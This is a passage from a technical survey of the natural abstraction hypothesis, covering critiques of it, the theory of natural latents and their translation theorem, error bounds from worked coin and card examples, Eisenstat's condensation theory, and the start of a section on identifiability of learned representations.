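A theory must also account for how hard a solution is to learn. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* pointed out that neural networks improve by small steps, so they struggle to find solutions that are useless until every part is in place. The commenter roughly estimated that learning time grows exponentially with the size of the largest piece the network must find at once. A solution with 1,000 parts may be out of reach if all of them must appear together, but feasible if the network can learn it in pieces of 50 that each help a little. Some rules cannot be learned in pieces, such as the rule for telling whether a hidden subset of the inputs contains an odd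 or even number of ones. A theory that ignored the difficulty of learning could correctly identify an excellent summary of an environment and still wrongly predict that any network would learn it.

### Which learners?

The hypothesis is about "a wide variety" of minds, which is vague enough to fit almost any result. If two systems have different concepts, a defender can say that the hypothesis was never meant to cover one of them. Wentworth's working answer in 2023 was that it covers "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". Brains and neural networks presumably qualify, but it is less clear which systems this description excludes.

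Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, asked which failures to converge on the same concepts would refute the theory of natural abstraction. A machine with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue". Someone who has never come across a laptop will have no concept of one. A tarantula will not form a good concept of Bulgaria, however many lectures on Bulgarian history it is exposed to. Harwood expected defenders to say that none of these cases refutes the theory, because the systems have different senses, different surroundings or very different brains.

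The last case is about goals. Two players each see a six-by-six grid of pixels and can move a cursor around to flip pixels between black and white. Player A scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Player B scores for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the central four-by-four square. Both must play using a program too short to list what to do at each of the 36 positions. Harwood expects A to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and B to form "rim" and "middle", even though they have the same environment and the same senses.

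Harwood concluded that minds converge only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. If "similar" has to mean "identical", all that remains is what Harwood calls the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis.

Wentworth replied that only the environment has to be much the same. Different senses matter less as a system becomes more capable. For example, people cannot see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once people had the technology to deal with them. He accepted the challenge about differences in goals and constraints, and said that if capable systems with different goals failed to converge, that would be one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis. He added the condition that the goals must reward fairly general abilities and the systems must have those abilities. The pixel players don't meet this condition because each needs to do only one thing.

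A commenter suggested making the players less narrow by putting them on the same board. A then has to learn about the rim and the middle to predict what B will do next. This works, but A learns those concepts because B has them, and removing B would also remove them from the environment.

Wentworth's reply is good because it commits him to something. But a defender could still respond to any missing concept by saying that the system was not capable enough. To prevent this, theorists would have to set a capability threshold in advance, using a measure defined without reference to concepts, such as scores on a broad range of tasks.

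A theory would also have to specify how much the concepts should change as the learner changes. Harwood reports a suggestion by the researcher Alex Altair that small differences in goals might produce only small differences in concepts, so that only an extremely contrived goal would lead to very alien ones. Harwood had found no work that made this precise.

A learner's limits can affect what it learns even when the architecture stays the same. A commenter on *An Ontology of Representations* (2026) described training one kind of network to learn which things occur close together in a sequence. A network that reached 97% accuracy on its training data memorised particular associations and transferred nothing to new material. When the body of text was too large to memorise, the network reached only 42.75% but learned concepts that also worked on novels it had never seen. This is an informal report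 of one set of experiments, but if it holds up, the architecture and the type of data alone would not have been enough to predict the difference.

### Does naturalness depend on the observer?

Harwood's objection is a recent version of one that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in the 1950s using a made-up word, "grue". Suppose something is grue if it is green and first examined before 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two concepts fit the evidence equally well but give different predictions for emeralds dug up after 2100. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but Goodman pointed out that people who grew up with "grue" and a matching word, "bleen", would need a date to define "green".

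Anyone who knows when an object was first examined can translate between green and grue, so a theory based only on information provides no basis for preferring one to the other. The best reply is that a grue detector needs more parts than a green detector, whatever words people choose. A green detector only has to respond to certain wavelengths of light, while a grue detector also needs a clock.

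Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, from the 1960s, raises a related difficulty. It shows that two swans are no more alike than a swan and a duckling if all properties count equally. The theorem treats every possible group of objects as a property that its members share. Two swans and a duckling can be grouped in eight ways, counting the empty group. The two swans appear together in two of these groups, the pair of swans and the group of all three birds. Each swan also appears with the duckling in two groups. In general, any two of n objects share 2^(n−2) properties.

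Properties do not count equally, because some are better for prediction. If you learn that a bird is a swan, you can guess its neck, feathers and diet. Learning that it belongs to the group "first swan or duckling" helps much less. But comparing properties this way requires a list of things to predict, so a theory must still specify its choice of variables.

Commenters on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* disagreed about this. One noted that colours which cluster tightly when described by their red, green and blue values may not do so when described by hue, saturation and lightness. Another replied that information theory does not depend on distances. If someone draws dots from two bell curves and then smoothly warps the page, the visible clusters may disappear, but the shortest description of the dots still involves two sources. Both have a point. If a whole colour counts as one observable,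 switching between the two systems recodes it harmlessly. If red, green and blue count as three separate observables, the switch mixes them, as the centre of mass mixed the positions of the two particles.

Even Wentworth's best example, a gas summarized by its pressure, volume and temperature, may depend on the observer. A critic objected that someone who cared only about the exact position of one molecule would have no use for pressure. Wentworth answered that caring about the molecule does not make its position predictable, because chaos leaves the observer with only those three quantities to go on. The critic then pointed out that this depends on what the observer's senses can distinguish, and Wentworth agreed.

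He does not think this matters much for capable minds, because they can build instruments to extend their senses and can learn new concepts when they need them. He compared their situation to a game in which players find out how to win only near the end. Until then, they do best by gathering resources and information and building general-purpose tools, all of which requires many concepts. Minds can also avoid natural abstractions, for example by simulating everything at the quantum level, but this could take an exponentially large amount of computation.

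The critics seem to have shown that whether an abstraction is natural depends on the learner as well as the world. This refutes the strongest version of the hypothesis, but it is a much smaller problem for a theory that takes the learner's limits as an input, because such a theory should predict different abstractions for different learners. The important question is then how much those abstractions differ, which only measurement can settle.

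### Naming a result that would count against it

In April, September and December 2021, Wentworth sounded optimistic about running experiments soon. By March 2023, almost two years after he announced his project to test the hypothesis, there had still been no major empirical test. Jenner, Lang and Chan found this worrying, especially as he regarded the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. They thought that ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on universality without the theory.

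Wentworth replied that he had run fairly simple checks the previous summer on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. He saw experiments as a way to get information quickly, and had little interest in producing a defensible proof at that stage. It was hard to know whether an experiment was measuring the right thing for the details he was still unsure of.

This is a fair description of early research, and it would be silly to run a laborious test of a definition that its inventor expects to replace. But an unfavourable result at that stage could have counted against the definition, the measurement or the hypothesis, with no way to tell which. The critics asked for more precision partly to fix this, since a critic can refute a precise claim with one counterexample but has to refute every reading of a vague one. One of the critique's co-authors later stood by the criticisms and still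 thought Wentworth's writing had been "wildly more optimistic" than the evidence justified.

### Physical systems and trained networks

*The Plan − 2025 Update* names two approaches to finding test cases. In the territory-first approach, researchers start from physical systems and ask what makes a particular summary uniquely suited to them. The gas is the model case, because the argument is mostly about chaos and hardly mentions the observer. In the mind-first approach, researchers train networks on real-world data, such as video, and study how the networks represent it. They then vary the architecture and the data and look for what stays the same.

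Researchers taking the mind-first approach hope to discover how networks encode the structure of their environment without first knowing what that structure is. They could then look inside a network to find abstractions nobody has thought of. Wentworth considers this approach much less developed than the other.

Physical systems make good tests because physicists often already know the right answer, and human writing has no influence on how a gas behaves. Success on these tests would show that a good summary exists, but not that any learner uses it. Even for physical systems, the theory is incomplete. Natural latents might show that pressure, volume and temperature are the variables to use for a gas, but they reveal little about the law that connects them.

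Trained networks show what learners do, but their data come from people, and *An Ontology of Representations* argues that even training on everything would not remove this influence. People chose the resolutions of satellite images, medical scans reflect the categories of human medicine, and protein data come from the few measurement techniques people have invented. Simulated environments avoid part of this problem. Theorists could work out a simulated system's natural abstractions from its rules and write down which ones a network should learn before training the network and checking what it learned.

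The table sets out what to ask of any theory of natural abstraction, whichever kind of data it faces.

| Requirement | What the theory must specify | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | How to divide the environment into observables | A different division can create or remove an abstraction |
| Distance and error | How far away the summary must be useful, and how accurate it must be | Only information that lasts for ever counts |
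| Discreteness | Which separate concepts the learner will have | Any mixture of the right information counts as a success |
| Encoding and cost | How hard the concept should be to read out, to learn and to use | Scrambled or unlearnable concepts count |
| Scope | Which learners it covers, with what limits and what level of capability | Defenders can dismiss any counterexample as the wrong kind of system |
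| Refutation | A possible result, named in advance, that would show the theory to be wrong | Nobody can tell whether the theory, the definition or the measurement failed |

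## Natural latents: when one mind's concepts must appear in another's

Two models of the world can make identical predictions and still work quite differently inside, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. A superhuman system could therefore agree with people about everything they can check without using any of their concepts. Researchers use the theory of natural latents to look for concepts that one mind can still be sure are implicit in another, without knowing much about how the other mind works.

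### The Telephone Theorem

The theory grew out of a theorem about information passed through many steps. In the game of Telephone, players whisper a message along a line. Call the original message M₀ and the nth player's version Mₙ. Each player hears only the player before, so nobody can add information about M₀, and the mutual information between Mₙ and M₀ never rises. It can't fall below zero, so it eventually levels off. From then on, each player passes on almost all the remaining information about M₀.

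Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* treats the physical world as a game like this. Things directly affect only their neighbours, so the heat of a toaster reaches a thermometer across the room through many layers of air. The layers can also be moments, such as successive snapshots of the molecules in a box of gas.

One message can pass all its information to the next only if the two always have something in common. Lang, one of the three critics from 2023, stated this precisely in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. The message Mₙ₊₁ has as much information about M₀ as Mₙ does if and only if there are functions f and g that satisfy f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1 and keep all the information the two messages contain about M₀. Wentworth calls such an equation a deterministic constraint. Conservation of energy gives such a constraint in the gas.

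Sometimes the constraint holds only in the limit. Suppose you cut two strings to match a first one and throw the first away, then cut two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an independent error with standard deviation σ. But each generation has twice as many strings as the last, so it adds less error to their average length. Over infinitely many generations, the variances of these added errors sum to σ²(½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = σ². So after any number of generations, the average measures the original string's length at least as well as a single cut would.

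A commenter found the mathematics "pretty tautological". One can always choose f(Mₙ) to be the full list of probabilities for M₀ given Mₙ, so the theorem doesn't explain why the constraint should be something as simple as energy. The summary also compresses the distant message to help someone guess the original, whereas an abstraction should compress a nearby object to help someone predict distant things. Finally, the theorem doesn't bear directly on whether two minds would share a concept.

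### Alice, Bob and two cards

When Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents, they saw the ability to handle approximation as a major advance on the earlier work. They gave the main results their current form in September 2025. In these results, two agents, Alice and Bob, each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. The agents may use entirely different latents, but they agree on two observables, X₁ and X₂, and give the same probability to every combination of the observables' values. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents divide up the environment in the same way, and the choice of variables can affect the result.

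For example, suppose a machine tosses a fair coin to choose red or black, then draws a random card of that colour from each of two packs. X₁ is the first card and X₂ is the second. If you see that the first card is a heart, you know only that the second is red.

Here, colour satisfies both conditions for a natural latent:

- **Mediation.** Once you know the colour, the first card doesn't help you predict the second. If Λ is the latent, P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] P[X₂ | Λ]. The error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information that the observables still share when you know the latent.
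- **Redundancy.** Either card on its own reveals the colour. The error is H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂), whichever is larger. This is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after you see one observable.

A latent that contains more information tends to satisfy mediation more easily but redundancy less easily. The suit of the first card mediates, but it isn't redundant because it can't be determined from the second card. A constant is always redundant, but it mediates only if the observables are already independent. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature nearly satisfies both conditions, because it explains what distant chunks of the gas have in common and can be estimated from any reasonably large chunk.

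### Why a mediator determines anything redundant

Suppose Bob's latent mediates between the two cards but doesn't settle their colour. Then Bob could know its value and still think both red and black were possible. He would also know that the cards match, so seeing the first card would help him predict the second. That contradicts the assumption that his latent mediates. So his latent must settle the colour, even if Bob has never thought about colour.

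The general theorem is that if Λ mediates between the observables and Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ determines Λ′. For two observables, a short argument also covers approximate cases:

1. Start with someone who knows Λ. Their uncertainty about Λ′ is the amount that X₁ would tell them about it, plus whatever uncertainty would remain after they saw X₁. The second part is at most H(Λ′ | X₁).
2. For the same person, X₁ tells them no more about Λ′ than it does about X₂ and Λ′ together. What it tells them about X₂ is the mediation error, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).
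3. Once they also know X₂, there are at most H(Λ′ | X₂) bits left to learn about Λ′.

Adding these up gives

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

If all three errors are zero, Λ leaves no uncertainty about Λ′. If they are small, it leaves only a little.

### Which concepts must translate

Suppose Alice's latent is natural, as colour is. Because it is redundant, any mediator that Bob uses must determine it, so Alice can be sure that her concept is a function of Bob's latent if she knows only that his latent is a mediator. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains its information. It is also the largest redundant latent, because it determines every other redundant latent. If Bob's latent is natural too, each of the two determines the other, so they contain the same information.

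Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either whole card as his latent, because once he knows one card, the other adds no information about it. Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, so each card alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition. The theorem assumes that Alice's latent mediates, because otherwise she could get a useless guarantee by choosing a constant.

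The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Bob's latent is the whole first card, and that card is the seven of hearts, he can work out "red", but Alice can't work out "seven" or "hearts" from the colour. Bob's latent may contain any amount of detail that hers lacks.

This could also help scientists judge which of their concepts will survive a change of theory. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world and a new theory explains everything that connects them, any natural latent the old theory had over those parts must be a function of the new theory's latents. Similarly, physicists already require general relativity to reduce to Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit.

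### A coin flipped 2,000 times

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a biased coin. Carol starts out thinking that every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which for coin flips is the majority result, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables, the coin's bias is Λ, and the majority result in the first batch is Λ′.

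The bias mediates perfectly, because the flips are independent once you know it. You can tell which side had the majority in the first batch with certainty from that batch, and usually from the second batch too. If 700 flips in the second batch were heads, the first batch almost certainly had mostly heads, but if 505 were heads, the first could easily have gone either way.

A thousand flips measure the bias to within about 0.03, so serious doubt remains only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That range covers 6% of the possible biases, and the doubt there is at most one bit, which suggests an average error of about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058 bits.

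The standard form of the theorem adds the larger redundancy error twice, so anyone who knows the bias should have at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority. Counting the two redundancy errors separately gives a tighter bound of 0.058 bits, because the first batch has no error. The actual uncertainty, calculated directly, is about 0.041 bits, so the guarantee is fairly close in this example.

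The majority result is redundant, but it isn't a natural latent. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, since a coin that lands heads 70% of the time in one batch will probably land heads about as often in the other. The majority accounts for less than one of those bits. The exact bias explains all the shared information, but no finite number of flips can reveal it exactly. *Approximately deterministic natural latents* therefore treats the bias of a die as a natural latent only "to reasonable precision". Rounding the bias more coarsely makes it easier to recover from one batch, but leaves more of the shared information unexplained.

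### Why grouping the flips helps

A simpler latent is whether the coin favours heads. After one flip that lands heads, Carol should be 75% sure that it does, which leaves 0.81 bits of her original one bit of uncertainty. After 1,000 flips, about 0.04 bits remain on average. Redundancy requires each observable to reveal the latent by itself, so it nearly holds when each observable is a large batch of flips, but is far from holding when each is a single flip. The remaining uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of flips, so batches of 4,000 would leave half as much as batches of 1,000.

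One could keep the flips separate and require only that all the flips but one reveal the latent. This weaker condition is easy to satisfy, since 999 flips give nearly the same estimate of the bias as 1,000. But Wentworth and Lorell's theorem then allows an error that grows with the number of observables, as with the separate die rolls in the previous section.

Grouping also weakens the condition Bob's latent must meet. If his latent makes all 2,000 flips independent of one another, it must also make the two batches independent, but the reverse isn't true. However, the theorem then applies only to what the batches have in common, so it doesn't cover a pattern that exists only among the flips within one batch.

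### How small can the errors be?

A small amount of noise can destroy an exact natural latent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) starts with a fair coin flip and a perfect copy of it. The result of the flip is an exact natural latent. If a new flip replaces the copy 1% of the time, the two variables still share 0.955 bits. But someone who sees only one of them can't work out anything about the other with certainty, so there is no longer an exact natural latent.

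Information theorists have studied this subject since at least 1973, when Gács and Körner measured what two variables share by the most information that can be computed with certainty from either one. In 1975, Wyner instead used the least information that an exact mediator can carry about them. For two fair bits that differ 10% of the time, Gács and Körner's measure is 0 bits, mutual information is 0.531 bits and Wyner's measure is 0.873 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal.

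*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) calculates how small the errors can be for two jointly Gaussian observables. It uses a weaker measure of redundancy error, the information that one observable adds about the latent once you have seen the other. If the latent mediates perfectly between the observables, this error is at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits for each observable, where ρ is their correlation.

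For the two particles in the previous section, whose positions have a correlation of 0.9 and share about 1.2 bits, the minimum is 0.46 bits. If some mediation error is allowed, the best compromise makes both kinds of error about 0.18 bits. As the correlation approaches 1, the minimum for a perfect mediator rises towards half a bit, but it drops to zero if the observables are identical.

In the coin example, the half bit arises because a second batch doubles the data about the bias, which halves the variance of the estimate. This adds about half a bit of information however large the batches are. Two observers who see the same noisy world from slightly different positions may therefore never share a concept perfectly. Half a bit is trivial next to a million shared bits but a large part of 1.2 bits, so how much this matters depends on how the concept is used.

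### Stochastic and deterministic latents

Wentworth and Lorell distinguish two versions of redundancy. A latent is deterministic if each observable alone determines it. It is stochastic under the weaker condition that, once you know one observable, the other adds no information about the latent.

A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) illustrated the difference between stochastic and deterministic natural latents with a foggy mirror and goose pimples. Suppose both appear when a room is colder than 15°C. If you see a foggy mirror, you know the room is colder than 15°C, and goose pimples add no information. But you still don't know the exact temperature, so temperature is a stochastic natural latent. Whether the room is colder than 15°C is a deterministic one. The example only works if the mirror and the skin change at about the same temperature.

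In an earlier paper, Wentworth and Lorell used stochastic latents and could prove only a weaker guarantee. They showed that Bob's latent contains all the information Alice's latent has about the observables, but not that he can work out the value of hers. If Bob knows only that the room is cold, he knows all he needs to predict the mirror and the skin, but he doesn't know whether Alice's thermometer reads 5°C or 10°C.

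Deterministic latents avoid this problem, but there might be far fewer of them. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one exists too. In April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof. They spent most of the next four months working on it themselves, then published their own proof.

Their proof relied on resampling, which replaces the latent's value with one drawn at random using only the information in one observable. The new latent satisfies one of the two redundancy conditions perfectly, because the other observable played no part in the draw. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* was supposed to show that the new latent would satisfy the other condition only slightly less well than the original did. The rest of the proof improved the latent as far as possible and merged values that had the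 same implications, until each observable nearly determined the result.

Alfred Harwood, who had earlier devised the game with black and white pixels, and Jeremy Gillen showed in October 2025 that the theorem about resampling was false. While looking for a repair, Wentworth and Lorell wrote that they were more than 80% sure the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. But the search for a counterexample to the main conjecture found none.

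*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proved a similar result using a different measure of error, but this didn't repair the original proof. The mistake only left open how often deterministic natural latents exist. It didn't affect the translation theorem, which has its own short proof.

On 11 August 2026, Lorell published a new proof after about a month of work with AI models. The proof checker Lean verified it. The proof covers any two observables with finitely many possible values. For every stochastic latent, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most C times as large, where C is the same number in every case.

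Lorell's proof gave C = 1,771, and later work reduced this to 96. Experiments suggest that the smallest possible value is around 2, and another proof showed that it is at least 1.948. If the stochastic errors add up to 0.01 bits, a C of 1,771 allows an error of 17.7 bits, which is usually too large for the guarantee to be useful. A C of 96 allows just under one bit, and a C of 2 would allow 0.02 bits. The proof is so convoluted that it gives little insight into why the result is true.

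Even so, the result may help researchers search for concepts in data. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they can find stochastic natural latents by looking for three measured variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Any one of the three then serves as a latent for the others, so researchers don't have to guess at a hidden quantity. A dataset with 100 variables has 161,700 possible triples, which a computer could easily check. The new proof implies that each triple that meets the condition also has a deterministic latent, although it doesn't give a convenient way to calculate it.

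### Tiny mixtures

The translation theorem allows small errors in the latents but assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that the theorem's guarantee can fail if their predictions are only close.

Alice and Bob consider a cable that carries a million random bits. X₁ is the message that goes in and X₂ is the message that comes out. If the cable works, the two are identical, and the message is an exact natural latent containing a million bits. If the cable is broken, the output is independent noise, and a constant containing no information is an exact natural latent. Alice gives a probability of 2^−50 to the cable being broken, and Bob gives the same probability to it working. Each of their natural latents is still accurate to about a billionth of a bit.

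The usual measure of the distance between two probability distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount of evidence that an observation from one distribution provides against the other. By this measure, Alice's and Bob's predictions are only about 50 bits apart, but their latents differ by a million bits. A small divergence in predictions therefore does not guarantee, in general, that the latents are similar.

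Some commenters doubted that this was a flaw. Odds of 2^50 to one are about a quadrillion to one, so Alice and Bob are extremely confident in two different worlds. A short piece of evidence can also be a good reason to change one's concepts, as one decisive experiment might make neuroscientists abandon a theory and reorganise their concepts of the brain. Another suggestion was that a realistic agent would keep "working" and "broken" as separate hypotheses, each with its own latents, instead of looking for one latent that covers both.

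The post also offers a partial repair, which is to redraw each observable at random, given the values of all the others, and use the redrawn values as the latent. In the cable example, Alice's and Bob's latents still differ by about a million bits, but the two agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the message. A proof added to the post in July shows that this method always gives some guarantee, but the guarantee is mediocre and gets worse as the number of variables grows.

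*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* instead uses idealised learners that consider every computer program that could have produced their observations. This version avoids the problem with approximate agreement, but both learners have to see the same data, and no real computer could run either of them.

The cable example is contrived, but a gap of 50 bits is realistic. If one language model predicts each word of a text 0.01 bits better than another on average, it will be 50 bits ahead after 5,000 words, even though the two could seem nearly identical on any single word. Their concepts might still match very well, but the size of the divergence alone could not guarantee it.

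### What this implies for a superhuman system

The translation theorem has consequences for superhuman AI, although the ones below are inferences from it and not results in the paper. Let Alice stand for people and Bob for a superhuman system. Suppose that three things are true of some pair of observables:

- People and the system make the same predictions about them.
- The system's latents mediate between them.
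- The human concept is a natural latent over them.

The human concept must then be a function of the system's latents, however much more intelligent the system is. This is a theorem, so experiments can't refute it, but they could show that real systems or human concepts don't meet its conditions.

Mediation may not be hard to satisfy. For example, a network might read a video one frame at a time, store everything it remembers in an internal state, and predict the remaining frames from that state alone. Under the network's own predictions, the state mediates between past and future frames, because past frames can affect those predictions only through the state. Any natural latent between past and future frames must therefore be a function of the state.

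This doesn't make the concept easy to find. The theorem treats the whole internal state as the latent, so it would hold even for a system that kept only a scrambled copy of everything it had seen. Researchers who want to locate a concept in a network need a much stronger result.

The theorem also barely constrains the system's other concepts. In the card example, Bob could have the concept of a suit, a rank, or something no person has ever considered, and Alice's guarantee would be the same. So we can use the theorem to predict that some human concepts will appear in a superhuman system, but not what superhuman abstractions the system will have.

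The first condition is the most worrying, because a superhuman system is useful mainly where its predictions are better than ours. People and the system might agree about the temperatures at two ends of a room but disagree about which patients will recover from an illness. A doctor's concept of the illness could be natural given the doctor's predictions but not given better ones. The guarantee therefore works best for concepts in areas people already understand well.

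Small errors could matter too. If the system's latents leave an average of 0.01 bits of uncertainty about a yes-or-no concept, yes and no could still be equally likely in one case out of a hundred. Most users would never notice, but a system that searches hard for unusual ways to achieve a goal might end up in those cases.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that a network's ontology could in principle be totally different from a human's, with no faithful translation between them, but that this is unlikely. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect a wide range of systems to use natural latents. First, a natural latent is the smallest summary that connects the observables, so a system with limited room for information would tend to compute it. Second, it contains the most information that any single observable can reveal, so a system coping with missing or unreliable inputs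 would tend to track it. These reasons are plausible, but they aren't theorems about how networks learn.

They also don't determine which natural latents a system would use. Adragna pointed out that any group of dogs may share properties beyond those of dogs in general, such as having grey fur and three legs. Twenty dogs form more than a million groups, and each might have its own natural latent. A network presumably won't have a separate concept for every group. Predicting which concepts it will have requires an account of its goals, its memory and how often it encounters each group.

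### Tests on data and networks

Nobody seems to have published a test of the translation theorem on real data or trained networks. The closest thing to one is Wentworth and Lorell's unsuccessful image editor. *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026) notes that a mature theory would lead from theorems to predictions to experiments, and that this mostly hasn't happened yet.

Some of the necessary tools exist. *Gacs-Korner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to estimate from samples how much information two variables share and how much is unique to each. *Lossy Common Information in a Learnable Gray-Wyner Network* (De Andrade, Harell and Bajić, 2026) describes a network trained to separate the information that several vision tasks share from the information that only one task needs. Both methods train the network to make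 this separation, but a test of natural abstraction would have to check whether networks make it without being trained to.

The work on Gaussian latents suggests a testable prediction. Suppose two observers track many features of an object, such as its shape, colour and position, and their views overlap less as they move apart. The best concept for them to share should lose its features one at a time, starting with those on which the views overlap least, instead of gradually becoming vaguer about all of them. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* proposes looking for this pattern in the representations of neural networks. If the features all faded together, that would count against the idea that networks learn the best approximate natural latents, at least where the data are close to Gaussian.

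## Other mathematical theories of shared concepts

A natural latent summarises what one chosen group of observables has in common. A mind needs thousands of concepts that apply to different, overlapping parts of the world, and natural latents are less useful for working out how to divide information among those concepts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, starts from that problem. Machine-learning researchers have also proved theorems about what two models must share if they make the same predictions, and about what an agent must know to be competent.

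### Condensation

*Condensation*, a 2025 review by Abram Demski, explains the theory with an information desk where a clerk looks up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Visitors ask one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, with no penalty for storage or for the clerk's thinking.

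Ordinary compression would be a poor way to store answers that are looked up one at a time. The shortest encoding of all the answers usually mixes them together, so answering one question would require decoding everything.

In the mathematical version, the answers are the observables and the notebooks are latents. The tags form the contribution relation, which specifies the latents that contribute to each observable. The latents that contribute to an observable must together determine it.

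Suppose a machine deals two cards to a left-hand table and two to a right-hand table. It tosses a coin to choose one colour for all four cards, then another coin for each table to choose one of the two suits of that colour. Finally, it gives each card a random rank from two to nine. Each card has 5 bits of entropy (one for its colour, one more for its suit and three for its rank), and all four together have 15. The clerk then has to fetch this many bits:

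| Notebooks | One card | Both left-hand cards | All four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| One notebook per card | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Separate notebooks for the colour, each table's suit and each card's rank | 5 | 8 | 15 |

The last system never fetches more bits than the answers contain, whichever cards the visitor asks about.

Eisenstat's simple score adds up the entropies of all the latents the clerk fetches. This overcharges if the left-hand suit notebook contains the word "hearts", which takes two bits on its own. Anyone who fetches that notebook also fetches the colour notebook, so only one of those bits is news. The conditioned score corrects for this. For a set S of questions, it adds up

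H(Y_A | every Y_B whose tags include all of A and more)

over each latent Y_A whose set of tags A overlaps S. The total can't be lower than the entropy of the answers. If it equals that entropy for every possible S, the latents form a perfect condensation.

If two people each have a perfect condensation of the same observables, then for any set of tags, each person has a collection of latents that carry all of those tags and possibly others. Eisenstat proved that each person's collection determines the other's. For example, one person might write "hearts" in the left-hand notebook, and the other might write "the first suit of that colour". The second phrase doesn't determine the first on its own, but it does when combined with the colour notebook, which is in the same collection because it carries the same two tags and more.

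Natural latents are a simple case of condensation. If some observables have an exact natural latent, you can get a perfect condensation by putting the latent in a notebook with every tag and filing each observable's remaining details separately. The four cards have a perfect condensation but no exact natural latent, because any latent that made them all independent would have to include the left-hand suit, which a right-hand card doesn't reveal. A latent does exist under the weaker condition that any three cards must reveal it, but it combines the colour and both suits into a single three-bit variable. Condensation divides this variable into three concepts and specifies which cards each is about. This is progress on discreteness, which the theory of natural abstraction lacked in 2023.

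Perfect condensation isn't always possible. One example has three observables, which are the results of two fair coin tosses and whether they match. Any two are independent, so no notebook can usefully serve two of them. Each needs its own one-bit notebook, so the clerk must fetch three bits for a visitor who asks about all three, although two bits would be enough.

Real observations also seldom reveal a concept exactly. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat gives a looser definition, "almost perfect condensation". It limits the number of latents and requires that each be nearly recoverable from any large enough group of the observables it contributes to. Groups of latents must also be nearly independent given the latents they share. An example is a collection of biased dice in which each observation is the sum of rolls of two different dice. A die's bias can be worked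 out from a large number of observations, though not from any single one.

If the latents are also well separated, meaning that no two contribute to almost the same observables, two such condensations should match one to one. This condition is hard to meet. Eisenstat considers a picture of a tree, with one latent for the tree's position and others for its branches. Someone should be able to work out roughly where the tree is even if a whole branch is missing from view. That works if branches are tiny compared with the tree, but many are not.

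A random walk, which moves up or down one step at a time, has the same problem. One person might summarise it by its position at noon, then fill in 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., while another starts with 1 p.m. Their latents don't match one to one, although a few of one person's values largely determine each of the other's. Eisenstat hopes to prove a useful theorem about such few-to-one matches. Since everyday objects often have parts at every scale, the theory may need such a theorem to handle most human concepts.

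Demski raises two other objections. The first is that condensation ignores computation time, so a notebook could contain a puzzle that would take the clerk a century to solve. The second is that the theory depends on visitors asking several questions at once. In the table, one notebook per card is already optimal for single questions, so a clerk who was only asked one question at a time would have no reason to form the concept of colour. Demski suggests adding a penalty for storage, which would favour shared concepts even for single questions, but nobody has yet worked out whether the theorems would still hold.

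The correspondence theorem also applies to stronger learners, though this is an inference and not a published result. A superhuman system might have a perfect condensation of a larger set of observables that includes all of ours, and assign ours the same probabilities as we do. If we cross out the tags for its extra observables and merge any notebooks that now have identical tags, the result is a perfect condensation of our observables, because answering our questions from it requires reading no extra bits. If we also have a perfect condensation, the system's concepts must correspond to ours wherever they bear on our questions.

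The system could still have concepts we lack. For example, there might be a fifth card that people never see and that always has the same rank as the first. People might record the first card's rank along with its scratches, as miscellaneous detail about that card. A system that also had to predict the fifth card would record the rank in a separate notebook. On this account, some superhuman abstractions would come from details that people treat as noise.

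### Models that make the same predictions

Condensation places no limit on how hard it can be to convert one mind's concepts into another's. Identifiability theorems can guarantee a simple conversion, but only for models of a particular form.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that share the same final step. From an input x, such as the text so far, the network computes a list of M numbers, f(x). It also has a list of M numbers, g(y), for each possible output y, such as the next word. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score called a logit, written f(x)·g(y). The model then converts the logits into probabilities:

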